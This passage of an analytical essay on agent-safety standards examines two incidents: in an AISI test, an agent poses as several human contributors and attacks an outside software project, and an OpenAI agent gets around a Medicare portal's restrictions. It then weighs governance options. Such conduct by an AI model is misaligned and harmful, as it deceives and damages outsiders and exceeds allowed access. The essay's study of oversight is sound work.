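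The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 29 of those days, and a rule requiring prompt notification could have eliminated most of that delay. The rule couldn't have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach, which may have been as long as 54 days. That would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or by Services Australia, whose systems never detected the intrusion.

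### What each function could have done

| Function | AISI test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Very little. The project was public. Reliable ownership data might have corrected the agent's belief that it was part of the test | Nothing. The portal was public and easy to find |
| Identity | Could have revealed that the false contributors came from one source, but only if GitHub made every contributor prove who they were | Could have revealed in June that the visitor came from OpenAI, if Services Australia had noticed the intrusion |
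| Authorization | Could have prevented the incident by limiting which sites the agent could use. The maintainer's power to refuse code did limit it | The portal's restrictions should have prevented the breach, but the agent got around them |
| Attestation | Could have revealed that a model with its filters off was connecting, if GitHub had asked for evidence | Could have revealed that the agent lacked the usual safeguards, if the portal had asked |
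| Audit | Revealed all 19 known actions, once AISI searched its records | Revealed the breach, up to 54 days later |
| Operations | Live monitoring could have limited the incident to minutes or hours | Could have limited the breach and shortened the delay in reporting it |
| Behavioural rules | Could have prevented it, if the model had reliably refused to deceive or attack outsiders | Could have prevented it, if the model had accepted the portal's refusal |

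Limits on internet access would have been the simplest protection in the AISI test. The institute already used detailed network controls in other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. It didn't need an agreement with any other organization to do so. But such limits would have been less useful for the Medicare agent, because any sensible list of allowed sites for research on Australian medical spending would include the Medicare statistics portal.

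The identity standards now in development would have helped little in the AISI test. Web Bot Auth lets an honest operator identify its bots to the websites they visit, but Mythos 5 was posing as several human contributors. To stop that, GitHub would have to make everyone prove they are a real person, including volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so an account didn't always belong to a single agent.

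Identity would have been more useful in the Medicare case. OpenAI wasn't trying to hide, and its network software could have signed every request without involving the model. Services Australia would then have had OpenAI's name in its logs on the day of the breach, though somebody would still have had to check them.

Better behaviour by the models would have prevented both incidents, and the much lower attack rates of the three other models in Anthropic's replays suggest that this is achievable to some degree. But relying on good behaviour alone would be risky. According to Infobae, Anthropic had not seen this kind of deception in any of its internal evaluations. AISI (2026) insisted in its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

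These incidents are also an unusually hard test for discovery and identity, because in both of them a single organization was running agents for its own purposes, with no chain of permission between companies. If an impostor had instead taken a diner's deposit, trustworthy discovery and identity would be near the top of the list and limits on internet access near the bottom.

### Four premises against a single body

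The argument against a single body runs as follows:

1. Agent safety needs several functions.
2. Those functions call for different expertise, evidence and powers.
3. No existing body has them all.
4. A body cannot bind work outside its charter.

It follows that no existing body can cover agent safety alone.

The first premise holds, although no single incident needs every function. Once an agent can reach other people's systems, its operator needs ways to limit it, see what it is doing and stop it. AISI could have prevented its incident just by keeping the agents off the internet. That works for a test on a simulated network, but a booking agent can't book anything without internet access.

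Of the second premise's three claims, the ones about expertise and evidence are the weakest, because they show only that a single body would need several departments. The expertise does differ, since an engineer who can find a flaw in a token format may not know why a model ignored a warning. The evidence differs too. A tester can check an agent card once, while Anthropic had to replay the same incident many times to learn how often the model would stop. But standards bodies already have separate departments. The IETF has seven subject areas, and NIST has separate centres for advanced AI and for applied cybersecurity.

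The claim about powers is stronger. GitHub could confirm that the agent had broken the site's terms of service and help remove what it left behind. The Australian government could set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. AISI could examine Mythos 5 only because developers give it access under voluntary agreements. A single body would need all of these powers over companies in many countries, and only governments could grant most of them.

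Existing law may also be hard to apply. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". If an offence depends on intent, a prosecutor would have to show whose intent it was, and no technical standard can establish that.

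Some powers are also safer in separate bodies, because a single body that wrote the rules for agents, tested the agents and investigated their failures would often be investigating itself. AISI designed the exercise, discovered the incident and wrote the first report on it, so it planned to have METR carry out an independent review. Anthropic made a similar agreement with METR after separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts and let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

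The third premise is true at present. NIST may come closest, but it can only advise. The EU can pass binding law but leaves the technical detail to others. The IETF's agent groups don't cover agent behaviour, and a few large companies control the Agentic AI Foundation. This doesn't rule out governments creating a new body with a wider remit. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and a national regulator could combine several of these powers within one country.

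The fourth premise is true, but it rules out only a body that gives orders to all the others. A body could still lead by example or persuasion, because influence doesn't always depend on authority. Bucknall and colleagues argue that internet and agent protocols both spread through network effects (each new user makes a protocol more useful to the others), and that whoever defines a successful specification gains a great deal of power without any formal mandate. A government can also write another body's standard into its contracts.

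The argument therefore holds against giving all the work to any one existing body, but it doesn't rule out a lead body that does some of the work and makes sure that others do the rest.

### The case for a lead body

The best reason to have a lead body is that no existing body's charter covers some important jobs. For example, nobody has specified whom an AI company should tell, how quickly or in what form, when it discovers that its agent has broken into someone else's system. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, so Services Australia handled it like any other report. A body responsible for all of agent safety might have noticed this gap before June.

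Gaps also form when each group assumes that another will do the work. According to the IETF minutes of the agentproto session, Suresh Krishnan said he expected the OAuth group to handle authorization and behavioural policy, including how to communicate what an agent may do. OAuth can limit an agent to making reservations, but it was not designed to express a rule such as "don't hold three tables when the diner needs one". A participant who heard Krishnan's answer might wrongly believe that someone was working on such rules.

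A lead body could also reduce duplicated effort. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) complain that protocol groups propose standards "in isolation", but then propose two more formats. One is a set of request headers that state an agent's identity, the person it represents and its purpose, which partly overlaps with Web Bot Auth. The other is an agents.txt file, a name that other proposals already use. With a lead body, they would at least have known where to take these ideas. Since Flanagan found little duplication among chartered groups, a lead body would help most with individual proposals.

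Small participants would benefit too. The maintainer who refused the malicious code has an interest in how agents identify themselves to software projects. Following that work means keeping up with at least six IETF groups (DAWN, OAuth, WIMSE, Web Bot Auth, RATS and SCITT) as well as the Agentic AI Foundation, the FIDO Alliance, W3C and NIST. At four hours a week for each, this would be a full-time job for the maintainer, while Google or Microsoft can send a different employee to each one.

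Finally, no organization is accountable for the whole system. The Record reported that the AISI incident and similar disclosures raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment. Each of those questions falls to a different organization or to none. A lead body would give the public someone to ask, but if it couldn't compel anyone to act, it would be blamed for problems it couldn't fix.

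A lead body would also spread its mistakes more widely than a smaller group could. If one had made MCP's 2025 design the standard for all agents, it would have locked in the sessions that MCP's developers removed a year later. If it had followed agentproto's proponents in leaving out behaviour, other groups might have assumed that someone else was covering the subject or that nobody needed to.

### Three arrangements compared

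A lead body would assign work and choose between rival designs. A coordinator would track who is doing what, point out gaps and bring groups together, but would have no authority over the groups' decisions. Under open competition, anyone could publish a design, and mergers or users' choices would later reduce the number of designs. The table compares how each arrangement would handle three problems.

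| Problem | Lead body | Coordinator without authority | Competition followed by consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DNS designs locate the same booking agent | Picks one, possibly the worse one | Publishes a comparison, but both may continue | Users decide; until then, restaurants may need to publish both |
| No standard way to stop another company's agent | Gives the job to a particular group | Reports the gap and looks for volunteers | Nothing happens until a large company needs it |
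| A company is slow to report an intrusion | Sets a deadline, but needs a law to enforce it | Offers a common report form and a list of contacts | Each company decides for itself, as OpenAI did |

Competition has sometimes removed duplicate standards, as when IBM merged its agent protocol into A2A. It is much worse at filling gaps, because there is nothing to merge when nobody has written a standard. Companies also have little commercial reason to write some standards, such as one for telling governments quickly and reliably about their own agents' break-ins, because doing so doesn't attract customers.

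A coordinator would be easier to set up than a lead body, because no organization would have to give up control. The IETF tried a light version at CATALIST, but no second meeting had followed by August. A coordinator therefore needs staff and a budget as well as goodwill. It also needs a way to assign each gap to a particular group. At the agentproto session, Roberta Robert welcomed having a dedicated place for the work so the idea would not get lost "in a sea of not being a working group".

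Some coordination on agent behaviour has begun outside the internet-standards bodies. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On 12 October AISI published a post on the technical practices that AI developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them. AISI has a practical advantage as a coordinator because it tests models from several companies and can compare them, but it is part of one government, and other countries and their companies may not accept it as neutral.

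Of the three, a coordinator with its own staff seems the best fit for most of the technical work. It could let users choose between two discovery formats and concentrate on the jobs that nobody has taken. But a company that wants to delay reporting an intrusion can ignore a coordinator, so reporting deadlines need to be set by law.

### TCP/IP and OSI as a precedent

The contest between TCP/IP and OSI is the best-known case of open development competing with formal standards bodies. TCP and IP, the basic protocols of the internet, came out of ARPANET, a research network of the US Defense Department. Bucknall and colleagues recount that an informal group of graduate students designed ARPANET's first protocol for communication between computers. It was designed for a single network of one kind, so it couldn't handle the radio and satellite networks that the department added in the early 1970s.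 TCP and IP, published in 1981, solved this problem.

The IETF grew out of the same community in 1986 and expected proposals to come with working software. David Clark, one of the internet's designers, later summed up its approach as "rough consensus and running code". OSI's committees wrote the specifications first. Manufacturers such as IBM and DEC backed OSI, but TCP/IP already had users in universities. The growth of the web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to replace, and the US and the EU gradually let their requirements to use OSI lapse.

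OSI's failure is good evidence that official support can't save a standard that is hard to implement and arrives after a working alternative. It counts against a lead body that would try to design everything in advance, as OSI's committees did. A body that only assigned work and checked for gaps would be less likely to fail in the same way.

TCP/IP also didn't spread through open competition alone. On 1 January 1983 ARPANET permanently disabled its old protocol, and every computer on the network had to use TCP/IP from then on. Because the network had one owner, whoever ran it could impose a change that might otherwise have taken years. No one has that kind of control over agents today, although MCP's lead maintainers have some over the official MCP software.

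The winning protocols did not start out safe either. TCP/IP could not verify a message's source address, so an attacker could pose as a trusted computer. In November 1988, a self-replicating program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, disabled more than 6,000 computers and showed how much the early internet had relied on trust between its users. Competition had selected a protocol that connected people well, and engineers had to add security afterwards.

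The analogy fails for agent safety in several ways. The US government paid for most of the early internet, and a small academic community had years to correct mistakes before the public arrived, whereas companies pay for agent protocols and released them straight into commercial products. TCP/IP and OSI also did the same job, so one could replace the other. DAWN's discovery protocol can't replace an audit record, and neither can replace a test of how a model behaves. Even if one format clearly won for each of these jobs, the winning formats would still have to work together.

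The most important difference is who benefits from adopting a standard. A university that adopted TCP/IP could connect to more computers, so self-interest pushed the network towards a common standard. The people at risk from an agent may not use the agent or its protocol. The software maintainer and Services Australia had no say in how AISI or OpenAI set up their agents, and network effects gave AISI and OpenAI no reason to protect them.

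### Fragmentation as early experimentation

Grace Rachmany suggested at the agentproto session that the present fragmentation is early experimentation. If so, it may be too soon to organize the field. The state of the work in 2026 gives this view some support, since many of the rival designs are still Internet-Drafts with few users, and DAWN's working group was less than two months old in early December. Choosing among the designs now would mean judging them largely by their documents, as OSI's committees did.

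The view is much less convincing for MCP, which is already in wide use. Weiqiang Cheng said at the same session that the IETF should set up working groups on agent communication to keep pace with outside communities. If the IETF waits for every experiment to finish, companies may settle the remaining questions in their own products, as they did with tools.

How long to leave designs open should depend on who is harmed when one of them fails. A restaurant that chooses to try a discovery format nobody else adopts loses a few bookings and can switch to another. When an agent attacks a software project or breaks into a government website, it harms people who never agreed to join an experiment. Cullen Jennings, who supports the agentproto work, told the session that some uses of agents may not have a reasonably secure solution today. Companies could keep testing those uses on systems they own,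 with limits on what the agent can reach, while the standards bodies debate formats.
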